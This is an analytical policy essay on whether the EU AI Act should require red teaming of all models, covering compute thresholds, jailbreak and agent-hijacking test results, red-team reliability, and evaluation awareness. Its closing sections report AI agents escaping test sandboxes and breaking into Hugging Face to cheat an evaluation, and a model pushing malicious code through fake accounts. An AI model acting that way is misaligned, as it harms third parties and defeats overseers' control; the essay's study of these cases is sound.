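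Google wanted models to be judged by their performance and offered car crash tests as an analogy. A crash test measures what happens to the dummy and leaves the engineering to the manufacturer. Likewise, if a developer can make a model safe by filtering its training data, there is no reason to require a different technique.

But crash tests work because regulators can fix the speed, the barrier and the dummy, whereas people attacking a model search for its weak spots. A result such as "the model refuses to help with weapons" means little without knowing how hard testers tried to get around the refusal. A rule about outcomes therefore has to specify the effort behind the test, and with it much of the test method. Google itself conceded that performance evaluations were "not commonly established or defined". And if performance decides which models the law covers, somebody has to run the benchmarks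 on all of them first, which would also be a universal testing duty, although a much cheaper one.

The Act's approach to test methods is fairly close to that of Google's paper, since it leaves the design of the tests open. The EU nonetheless kept the compute threshold. Providers must give their methods and relevant results to the AI Office but not to the public, which partly addresses Google's concern that disclosure would help attackers.

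### Open models from volunteers and universities

Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, criticised Parliament's draft of the Act as "one size fits all" in *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models*. It said the draft treated a powerful new model the same as a small improvement to an existing one, and did not distinguish between a company releasing a model as part of its business and a researcher sharing one for others to study.

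A company that sells access to a model has revenue, lawyers and customers, and it can watch for misuse and change the model when something goes wrong. A university group that posts a model's parameters may no longer have funding for the project. It doesn't know who downloaded the files and can't fix their copies. In a volunteer project, it may be unclear who would sign the test report. If these groups had to meet a duty designed for OpenAI, many would not publish their models, and other researchers would lose models that they can take apart and study.

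Stability AI proposed counting a free release as placing a model on the market only if it was part of a commercial activity. Authorities could judge this from the developer's statements about the model, contracts with companies using it, and financial interests. The full duties would still apply to a model that someone used, or meant to use, in a high-risk system, and such systems could use only models that complied. In effect, the cost of compliance would fall on whoever wanted to make serious use of the model.

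The objection is that the harm a model does doesn't depend on why somebody uploaded it. Tarn would be just as useful to the two fraudsters if a university had trained it. The line between commercial and non-commercial release is also blurry, since a company may give a model away to attract customers for its paid services. The final Act's partial exemption for open models and the guidelines' lenient treatment of people who only fine-tune address much of Stability AI's complaint, but a testing duty on every model would revive it.

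Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, was more worried about which risks the tests should look for. In *EU AI Act* (2024), its comments on the first draft of the Code of Practice, it argued that the list of systemic risks copied the priorities of a few large developers. It thought the more likely danger was companies deploying immature AI in critical places, where faulty AI-written code could, for instance, cause a worldwide outage. It wanted developers to supply information and independent researchers to do most of the work on risk, so that small developers wouldn't each have to repeat it.

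Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), commenting on the third draft, argued that cyber offence, one of the four specified risks, was concrete enough to measure, and that developers could reduce the cost of testing for it by working together. It called the other three "an impossible challenge" for open developers, because there was no scientific consensus on how to show that they had tested properly. It argued that a large company could always produce a report loosely related to manipulation or loss of control, while a small one that relied on shared, published methods would have none to use. Hugging Face suggested moving those three to the list of risks that developers only have to consider. It also doubted that the rules would reach only 5 to 15 companies, because small teams were already building state-of-the-art systems.

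The point about missing methods is a good one, and it is a stronger objection to a universal duty than to the present one, because far more of the developers under a universal duty would be small. The drafters kept all four risks anyway. Hugging Face's judgement that loss of control was closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard has held up poorly. A little over a year later, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face itself. The open letter on enforcement that Uuk summarises counts attacks by AI systems on European IT systems that year as loss-of-control incidents. None of this shows that a small open model could do the same, or that its developers would know how to check.

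Even after the break-in, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, argued in September that existing cyber laws were probably enough, according to Bolt (2026) in *Even After an AI Cyberattack*, an article on the conservative site Townhall. But laws against hacking mostly apply after a break-in, while a test before release is meant to prevent one. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act, though future incidents may not be.

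In November, Delangue put the chance of AI wiping out humanity close to zero and said the real danger was development behind closed doors, according to Sina's *Hugging Face CEO：AI“末日风险”接近于零，真正危险来自闭门造车* (2026). His company, Hugging Face, has an obvious interest in open models. Nvidia may soon share that interest, since it plans to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia : Hugging Face défend l’IA open source* (2026). Still, the summer's incidents began inside closed laboratories with unreleased models, which fits both his view and a duty aimed at the few companies that build such models.

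A wider duty would also have to cover developers outside the EU. Stan reports in *Hugging Face CEO* (2026) that Chinese models account for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face.

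## Do smaller models carry the risks that red teaming looks for?

Whether smaller models are safe enough to exempt depends on the type of harm. Almost any language model can write threats and scam letters, so the risk there depends on how reliably the model refuses. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the risk also depends on how much less capable the models below the threshold are than the leading models.

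### What lies just below the threshold

"Smaller" is a slightly misleading word for these models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer's report on a family of open-weight models, gives its largest model, V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion parameters. But V4-Pro is a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each token, and only the active parameters count when estimating compute. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later and leaner model of the same design. Applying the usual approximation of 6 × parameters × tokens to the published figures gives:

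| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | First-stage training compute | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 25% |
| V4.1-Flash | 8 to 16 billion | 45 trillion | 2.2 to 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 22–43% |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 97% |

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that Recital 111 of the Act counts compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, in addition to the first stage of training. If DeepSeek spent a little over 3% as much compute on later training as on the first stage, V4-Pro is above the threshold. Regulators would have to rely on the company's own figure, because neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical check on the compute that developers report, as Ansari (2026)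 notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

So tests of V4-Pro are evidence about models at the very top of the exempt range. A model at 10^23 FLOP, where the Commission's general-purpose category begins, is trained with about a hundredth of V4-Pro's compute.

### Illegal and abusive content

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. With a common jailbreak added, R1-0528, the most resistant of the DeepSeek models, answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The requests included phishing and malware, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates the original R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold.

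CAISI had a stake in the results, which the US commerce secretary announced as proof that American AI dominates. But a gap of 86 percentage points is hard to attribute to bias, and FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found much the same weakness in V4-Pro. The model blocked every direct harmful request, yet low-skilled attackers got past its safeguards 98–100% of the time in every area tested.

Size probably isn't the cause. The American group included GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, and the open-weight gpt-oss. None of these tests varied a model's size while keeping its developer and training the same, so they can't isolate the effect of size. The results fit the simpler explanation that some developers put much more work into refusals than others.

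In FAR.AI's test, a jailbreak published for V4-Pro's predecessor worked on V4-Pro without any changes. The flaw was already public, so DeepSeek didn't need a red team to discover it. This complicates the case for a universal duty, because a rule that required testing but not repair might have changed nothing.

Open-weight models can do better than this. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers sent 30 hacking requests with an openly criminal purpose, then repeated them with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with or without a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. With only 30 requests, one changed answer moves the refusal rate by more than three percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. The refusals depended on how the request was framed. GLM-5.2 refused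 none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building a working attack on a browser component.

Agent hijacking through prompt injection is another harm that requires little capability. In the 2025 tests, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow the planted instructions. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on login details. GLM-5.2 again did better, and none of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. When an automated attacker tailored its attempts to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

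### Serious cyberattacks

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro four to seven months behind the leading closed models, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On a long simulated attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been a leading model. UK AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

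DeepSeek put V4-Pro three to six months behind on reasoning, while CAISI put it about eight months behind across five subjects. CAISI's estimate is probably the better one for general ability, because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that aren't public, while DeepSeek reported results on benchmarks it chose itself.

The scores show how uneven the gap is. They come from CAISI's two assessments and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

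| Test | V4-Pro | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond), solved | 32% | 39% | – | 71% |
| Browser attacks (ExploitBench), progress markers reached | – | 21–24% | 32% | 57% |
| Browser attacks that took full control, out of 41 | – | – | 0 | 20 |
| Simulated company network, average step reached out of 32 | – | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
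| Science olympiad problems (FrontierScience), solved | 74% | 75% | – | 83% |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA), correct | 90% | 91% | – | 96% |

Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of browser attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. But in one of ten attempts it completed an entire simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. Their simulated network had no defenders, and they did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

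K3 is probably above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but this isn't certain. *On Kimi K3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, puts it at 65 billion active parameters, and training a model of that size would pass the threshold after about 26 trillion tokens. NVIDIA lists the amount of K3's training data as undisclosed, but DeepSeek used at least 32 trillion tokens for each model in the first table. If K3 was trained on as much, it is above the threshold. *On Kimi K3* also describes it as not much bigger than GLM-5.2, which could be on either side.

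A lag of a few months between closed and open-weight models gives little protection anyway. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. If the lag of four to seven months held, an open-weight model of that standard would arrive between August and November. UK AISI warned against assuming that open models would repeat the jump. On 14 August, though, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it considered so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai then published the weights.

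### Biology and the models the Act leaves out

V4-Pro trails GPT-5.5 by only five or six points on both science tests, compared with 39 points on the hacking puzzles. If would-be attackers mainly lack knowledge, models below the threshold may already give them most of the help that the leading models could. The gap could be much wider if attackers mainly need someone to guide them through weeks of failed laboratory work. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash still trails much larger models on long scientific tasks that require expert knowledge.

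Neither science test measures how much a model would help someone build a weapon. CAISI put sensitive biology questions to GLM-5.2, which answered more of them than the American models and fewer than other Chinese ones. But CAISI scored only whether the model answered and in how much detail, so a wrong answer would have counted the same as an equally detailed correct one. Finding out whether V4-Pro or GLM-5.2 would bring a novice closer to a biological weapon would take an uplift trial.

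Specialised biological models learn from protein or DNA sequences and can propose new ones. Training a model with 40 billion parameters on 9 trillion letters of DNA would take about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, over twenty times the European Commission's compute threshold for a general-purpose model. But the model would probably not count as general-purpose, because it produces sequences instead of language, images or video.

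A duty on "every general-purpose model" would therefore not cover most of these models, although many researchers would call them foundation models. The Commission couldn't bring them in by designating them or by lowering the threshold, since both apply only to general-purpose models. Epoch AI found no biology models above 10^25 FLOP in a survey that covers releases up to about mid-2025.

Compute is an especially poor guide to the capabilities of specialised models. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, give a harmless example from image segmentation, the task of outlining objects in a picture. A specialised model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 on a standard test, while a general one with 3 billion scored 73.4. This shows that we can't judge from its size whether a small biological model is dangerous, but it isn't evidence that such a model is. Raman,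 Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, are more concerned about general models working together with small specialised tools. A red team could test for that by giving the general model access to the tools.

### Why training compute can misjudge a model

The simplest reason is progress. In Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, better training methods and data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. If a given level of ability takes C₀ FLOP today, then after t years it takes roughly

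C₀ / 3^t

An ability that required 10^25 FLOP when negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023 would require about 3.7 × 10^23 three years later. By early 2028 it would require less than 10^23, the bottom of the general-purpose category. This rate of decline is an average that will vary by skill, and it can be faster in individual cases. DeepSeek says the base version of V4.1-Flash roughly matches that of V4-Pro, which came out about five months earlier and used more than twice the compute.

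Distillation is another reason. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a distilled model can be up to ten times smaller than its teacher, the model whose outputs it learned from. How much ability survives depends on the subject. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a series of smaller models, their scores, as Epoch AI reports them, were:

| Model | Active parameters | Maths problems (MATH) | Graduate science (GPQA) |
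|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model keeps most of the mathematical ability but answers only about a third of the science questions correctly, not far above the quarter expected from guessing. So a small distilled model could be dangerous at one narrow skill while scoring poorly on a broad benchmark. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities.

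The guidelines close part of this gap. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a distilled model's total includes the compute used to train the original model, even if the distilled model's own training took little compute. A company that distils its own model can count this, but one that distils a competitor's model doesn't know the original model's compute and may not admit to having used that model. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 was an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to a request for comment.

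Users can also improve a model's performance after training by spending more compute on each answer, which the Act's count leaves out. The model can work through a problem at length, or try many times and keep the best attempt. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can make up for about 100 times less training compute. By that estimate, a model trained with 10^23 FLOP could sometimes perform like one trained with 10^25. An answer that normally costs a tenth of a cent would then cost between ten cents and a dollar, which someone who needs only a few good answers could easily afford.

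More thinking makes up for only some of a smaller model's weaknesses. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash, given a large thinking budget, comes close to V4-Pro on reasoning but trails on factual knowledge and the hardest agent tasks. More thinking still makes cheap models more useful to an attacker. UK AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at its simulated network cost $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

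Pistillo and Villalobos also describe model expansion, in which a developer grows a trained model into a larger one instead of training from scratch. They estimate that this saves 20–76% of the compute. They propose that regulators correct for each of these methods when adding up compute, which seems reasonable in principle but depends on developers reporting what they did.

Compute is still a good indicator of which companies are ahead. Epoch AI guesses that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can narrow the gap through distillation and copied ideas but probably can't close it. Compute is a weaker indicator of whether a model has passed a fixed level of danger, because that level takes less compute to reach every year. In 2025, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Pinsent Masons that many models were probably above the threshold, and that DeepSeek had shown developers could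 reach frontier capabilities with less compute. He said the threshold should change over time, though the number of models above it is a reason to raise it and the falling compute requirement is a reason to lower it.

### What a model adds, and what open weights change

A model that can do harm doesn't necessarily make the world more dangerous. Marginal risk is the difference it makes:

marginal risk = expected harm with the model available − expected harm without it

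Gupta and colleagues want regulators to compare AI models with search engines and other existing technology before calling them dangerous. By that standard, one more small model that can write phishing emails adds very little risk, since criminals already have many to choose from and would mostly switch to another if it were blocked.

This reasoning applies to people who go looking for a harmful model, but not to someone in distress who gets dangerous advice from the chatbot they are using. That advice is just as harmful if other chatbots would have given it too, and fixing this one would help its own users. Testing a small model for accidental harm can therefore be worthwhile even if it is no worse than its competitors.

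The answer also depends on the baseline. Suppose each of ten releases increases successful attacks by 5% over the one before. Every release looks acceptable compared with its predecessor, but together they increase attacks by 63%. Raman and colleagues recommend measuring increases in risk against an "appropriate" base case, but someone still has to decide what is appropriate. The US standards institute NIST, CAISI's parent body, is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring uplift, so an agreed method is still some time away.

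People who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so CAISI treats the results of its refusal tests as a lower bound on how easy such a model is to misuse. GLM-5.2's good score against jailbreaks covers only prompts given to the model as published, and is little evidence of what a determined criminal could do with a downloaded copy.

Testing an open-weight model with its safeguards off is more informative than testing it with them on. A model can also pose a serious risk without being the best in the world. The closed models that outperform Kimi K3 come with monitoring and filters, so the strongest model a criminal can run unobserved may well be several months behind them.

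### Which harms fall below the threshold

Smaller models clearly carry the risks of illegal content, phishing and hijacked agents. R1 was trained with less than half of 10^25 FLOP and failed badly on all three, and nothing suggests that these harms stop at some lower level of compute. A smaller model may add little to the misuse that other models already allow, which weakens the case for testing every such model against deliberate misuse, but not the case for testing whether it harms its own users.

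The risk of cyberattack doesn't fall clearly on either side of the threshold. V4-Pro, which is probably within a few percent of the threshold on one side or the other, can do a fair amount of hacking. At least until July 2026, the strongest attacks came only from closed models well ahead of it. GLM-5.3 may have changed that. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), its developer says it used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from later training. If so, a model can gain a dangerous capability without a new pretraining run.

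There is too little evidence to say whether smaller models carry biological weapons risks. Models just below the threshold have nearly as much scientific knowledge as the leading models, but that isn't the same as being able to help someone build a weapon. The specialised biological models are below the threshold, and most don't count as general-purpose AI models under the Act.

There is even less evidence on loss of control. CAISI tested GLM-5.2's abilities, its resistance to hijacking and its refusals, but not whether it would deceive its operators or try to avoid being shut down. A model that usually stalls a third of the way through a simulated attack seems unlikely to get far by itself, but that is an inference from a hacking test.

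Nearly all the worrying results on dangerous capabilities come from models trained with more than about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. These results support examining models just below the threshold more closely, or testing capability directly. They give little reason to test whether a one-billion-parameter model trained with 10^23 FLOP can help with weapons, at least until that much compute produces much more capable models than it does now.

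## How reliably does red teaming find and reduce risk?

Red teaming can provide strong evidence that a model has a flaw, but much weaker evidence that it has none. A law can still reasonably require it, because finding some flaws is useful even if testers miss others. But officials would be wrong to treat a test that finds no flaws as proof that a model is safe, or to rank companies by attack success rates that the companies produced themselves.

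### The choice of red team

In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) measured how much a red-teaming result depends on the attacker. They used a well-known automated method in which one language model, the attacker, writes questions meant to provoke offensive answers. Each question is a template such as "Why do you not like GROUP people?", and the testers replace GROUP with the name of a legally protected group. They then score the answers for toxicity and count an attack as successful if the score exceeds a chosen threshold.

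The method's inventors had used a closed attacker model with 280 billion parameters, so anyone who copies the method has to pick a different one. Zollo and colleagues picked seven, had each write 1,000 templates, used "women" as the group, and put the resulting questions to four chatbots. This produced 28 success rates, which together made it fairly clear that Meta's Llama3-8B had the weakest protection of the four chatbots. But a developer who had reasonably chosen to use only Mistral-7B to write the attacks would have concluded that Llama3-8B was the least discriminatory.

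A developer who picks one attacker in good faith may get a misleading result by chance, but a developer can also try all seven and publish the most favorable result. Zollo and colleagues call this selective reporting discrimination hacking, or d-hacking, and point out that companies can do it without meaning to. For example, a team may be doing it if it keeps adjusting its test until the numbers look sensible.

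Results also depend on how the test is run. Zollo and colleagues asked provocative questions both on their own and in the middle of simulated conversations about maths or health. Gemma-2-9B looked less discriminatory than the smaller Gemma-2-2B when the questions were asked on their own, but more discriminatory when they came during a conversation. The fairness results also changed with the model's sampling settings, which control how random its answers are and which users can adjust.

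This was a small experiment on models that are now old, with one kind of harm and no human attackers. Later results are consistent with it, though. Gray Swan's two attackers got very different success rates against Fable 5.1, and Anthropic's chemists disagreed widely about how much its model had helped them. Neither comparison ranks several models with several attackers, so they don't show how often changing the attacker would reverse a ranking of today's models.

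Zollo and colleagues suggest using a panel of different attackers, and publishing the code, prompts and attacker models so that others can repeat the test. A panel would have exposed the problem with Mistral-7B. But a company that knows the panel in advance can train its model against those attacks, so a regulator would want a fixed set of attacks to compare models, plus a part where testers choose their own attacks to find new weaknesses. Both parts cost money, and a small provider might manage only the fixed set, which is closer to a benchmark.

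The Act requires providers to document their tests, but the documents may not reveal the choices behind them. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) complains that providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy to make such choices visible without prescribing them. Given the Mistral-7B result, a good first question for the AI Office would be which attackers a provider tried and why it reported the one it did.

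### Harms outside the model

Even a perfectly consistent red team can test for the wrong risks. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that current practice concentrates on flaws in individual models and misses harms that come from users and surrounding systems. In their account, red teaming began as a way to challenge a plan before anyone carried it out, but AI companies mostly use it after they have built a model, when it is too late to question the decision to build it.

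Majumdar and colleagues want red teaming at seven stages, from the first idea for a system to its retirement. At the beginning, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI and how the system might hurt people even if it worked. During design, it would check whether users might rely on the system too much and whether the system shows them when its output is uncertain. Lawyers, ethicists and specialists in the field would take part alongside engineers. Majumdar and colleagues also cite research showing that most tests are in English only, and that most employees who do red teaming know little about law, history or culture.

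Another experiment by Zollo and colleagues shows that a model can look fair when the system that uses it is not. They generated 250 CVs for a social work job and made four copies of each, identical except for names typical of white, Black, Asian or Hispanic applicants. Five language models summarised the CVs. The researchers scored the summaries with ROUGE, a standard measure of how much a text overlaps with a reference text, and each model's scores were about the same for all four groups. Another language model, acting as hiring manager, then used the summaries to decide whom to interview. With summaries from Llama-2-7B, which had the best ROUGE scores, it selected white applicants at a rate about 5% higher than Black or Hispanic ones. With Gemma-2-2B's summaries, the largest gap was under 2%.

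When Llama-2-7B wrote its summaries without seeing the names, the manager became much less biased, so most of the problem was in the summaries. The manager was simulated, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over to real hiring. The remedy that Zollo and colleagues tried is more useful than those numbers. They compared the summaries' tone, length and mentions of qualities that a social worker needs, and Gemma-2-2B was fairer on those measures. A test of the model could therefore have caught the harm, provided the testers knew that someone would use it to screen job applicants.

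Majumdar and colleagues describe red teaming of the model and red teaming of the whole system as complementary, and they want both. The Act divides testing along similar lines, as does Hacker and Holweg's plan.

The second level is often missing in practice, because the Act's rules for high-risk products are not yet in force and won't cover most chatbots. The critique is also a stronger objection to a universal duty than to the present one. A leading model's ability to attack computer networks is largely a property of the model, so testers can find it by testing the model alone. Many of the harms from smaller models depend on where they are deployed, and a provider that tests its model without knowing its uses will miss many of these.

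### Whether the repairs hold

Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming is just for show unless the organisation tracks the findings, fixes the serious problems and checks that the fixes caused no new ones. Most of the evidence on how well such fixes work comes from comparing successive generations of models.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of studying more than 30 leading systems. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement, the time its red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. But every system was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass, and protection varied between companies.

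If the older model took ten minutes to jailbreak, a 40-fold improvement means the newer one takes a little under seven hours. For an attacker who pays an expert €100 an hour, the cost rises from about €17 to about €670. That would deter a casual troublemaker, but probably not a criminal gang. If someone publishes the jailbreak, others can also use it without repeating the work until the developer blocks it.

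The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of red teaming either, since a new generation also differs in its training data and filters. Red teaming presumably contributed, as the British government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the institute working with companies to strengthen safeguards based on its findings. To measure the effect properly, new attackers would have to test two copies of one model, only one of them repaired, without knowing which is which.

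OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol has the same limitation. Astra let through about 80% fewer cyber jailbreak requests than Sol, but it is a different model, and the rate doesn't predict how well it would resist a new kind of attack.

Repairs seem to make attacks slower and harder without ending them. The gains are probably largest at companies that have done little so far. A common jailbreak worked on DeepSeek's R1-0528 almost every time, so that model had far more room for easy improvement than the American models in the same test. This is a reasonable argument for a wider duty, but only where the company acts on the results and users can't easily remove the repair.

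### From test results to risk

Regulators care about the risk of harm, and a success rate is only part of what they need to estimate it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to identify what else an estimate would need. Nuclear engineers can trace an accident back to the failure of particular pumps and valves, give each failure a probability and combine the probabilities. This works because they can list most of the ways a reactor fails, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose model, which people use for almost anything.

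The Code of Practice asks providers to model systemic risks with state-of-the-art methods, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what those are. One candidate is a Bayesian network, which links the steps of an attack by their probabilities and updates them as evidence arrives, including evidence from red teaming. A stripped-down version shows how much a clean result should reassure anyone. Let p be the chance, before testing, that a model has a serious flaw, and v the chance that the red team would find it. If the team finds nothing, the chance that the flaw exists falls to

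p × (1 − v) / (1 − p × v)

Suppose a model has a 10% chance (p) of containing a flaw, and a red team reports finding none. If the team had a 90% chance (v) of finding the flaw if it existed, the chance that the model has it falls to 1.1%. With v at 50%, it falls to 5.3%, and with v at 10%, only to 9.1%. The team could submit the same report in all three cases. One way to estimate v is to plant a flaw in a copy of the model and see whether the team finds it, which would give the AI Office more information than another page of failed attacks.

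### When the model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test might behave better than it otherwise would. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as intended.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses a stricter measure from Anthropic, which assesses whether a model acts on the possibility that it is being tested rather than only considering it. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that test awareness was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier Claude models.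 But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

The possible effect is easy to calculate. Suppose an audit of 4,100 sessions, about the size of Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1, finds no serious misconduct. The usual upper bound on the rate is then about 0.07%. If suspicion makes the model behave well in a share a of the sessions, the bound for real use becomes

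bound from the audit / (1 − a)

The bound rises to 0.13% if *a* is 43%, which changes little, and to 1.8% if *a* is 96%, which would be alarming for a widely used agent. These are pessimistic readings of the 43% and 96% figures, because neither shows that the model was hiding worse behaviour.

Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. UK AISI rebuilt the setting of a security incident involving an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, to find out why the model had targeted real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies produced similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues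 therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether this is because training improved or because the models recognised they were being tested. If two expert organisations can't settle that for one model they both examined closely, the AI Office will struggle to do so from a provider's report.

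Test awareness distorts capability tests less than refusal tests, where a model that suspects a test may refuse more readily than it would with a real criminal. A model that completes a difficult hacking task can do that task, whether or not it suspected a test. Failure is more ambiguous, because the model might be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Testers can look for this by retraining the model on the task or comparing its results on related ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judges strong covert capabilities unlikely, but lists them among its limitations, along with the possibility that test awareness is more common than the company believes.

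Developers can fall back on monitoring a model after release, typically by having one AI agent review another's actions and written reasoning. But UK AISI reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are also weakening.

### Tests that caused incidents

Testing a capable agent can itself do harm. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems to cheat on their evaluation (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The testing had produced the information needed to prevent the break-in, but the people running it didn't use it. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had noticed models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports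 that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

UK AISI also had an incident that month, while testing the hacking ability of Mythos 5. The model's task was to retrieve data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

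UK AISI had given the model internet access because a real attacker would have it. Under the Code of Practice, testers should likewise match what misusers could manage, but this realism can make a better test of hacking ability more dangerous too. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and, by the start of October, had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests. It could then resume most of its work, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

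Anthropic has raised its count of its own incidents from three to four. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed some tests that had internet access. The fourth incident happened in January 2026, but nobody noticed it until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. All four incidents happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, which had told Claude it had no internet access, although a configuration error had given it access.

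These incidents are a reason to regulate how companies test, but only a weak reason to exempt smaller models. A model that only writes text can't break into anything during a test, and one that is bad at hacking is unlikely to get far. The risk would grow if a wider testing duty led inexperienced companies to run realistic hacking tests on capable agents, which could plausibly happen with models just below the 10^25 threshold.

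### The Commission's inquiry

In October, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on the breaches and on whether they affected organisations in the EU (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open in December or January, but the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. According to Constantin, Virkkunen has said that the Commission's first round of requests to leading providers also covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

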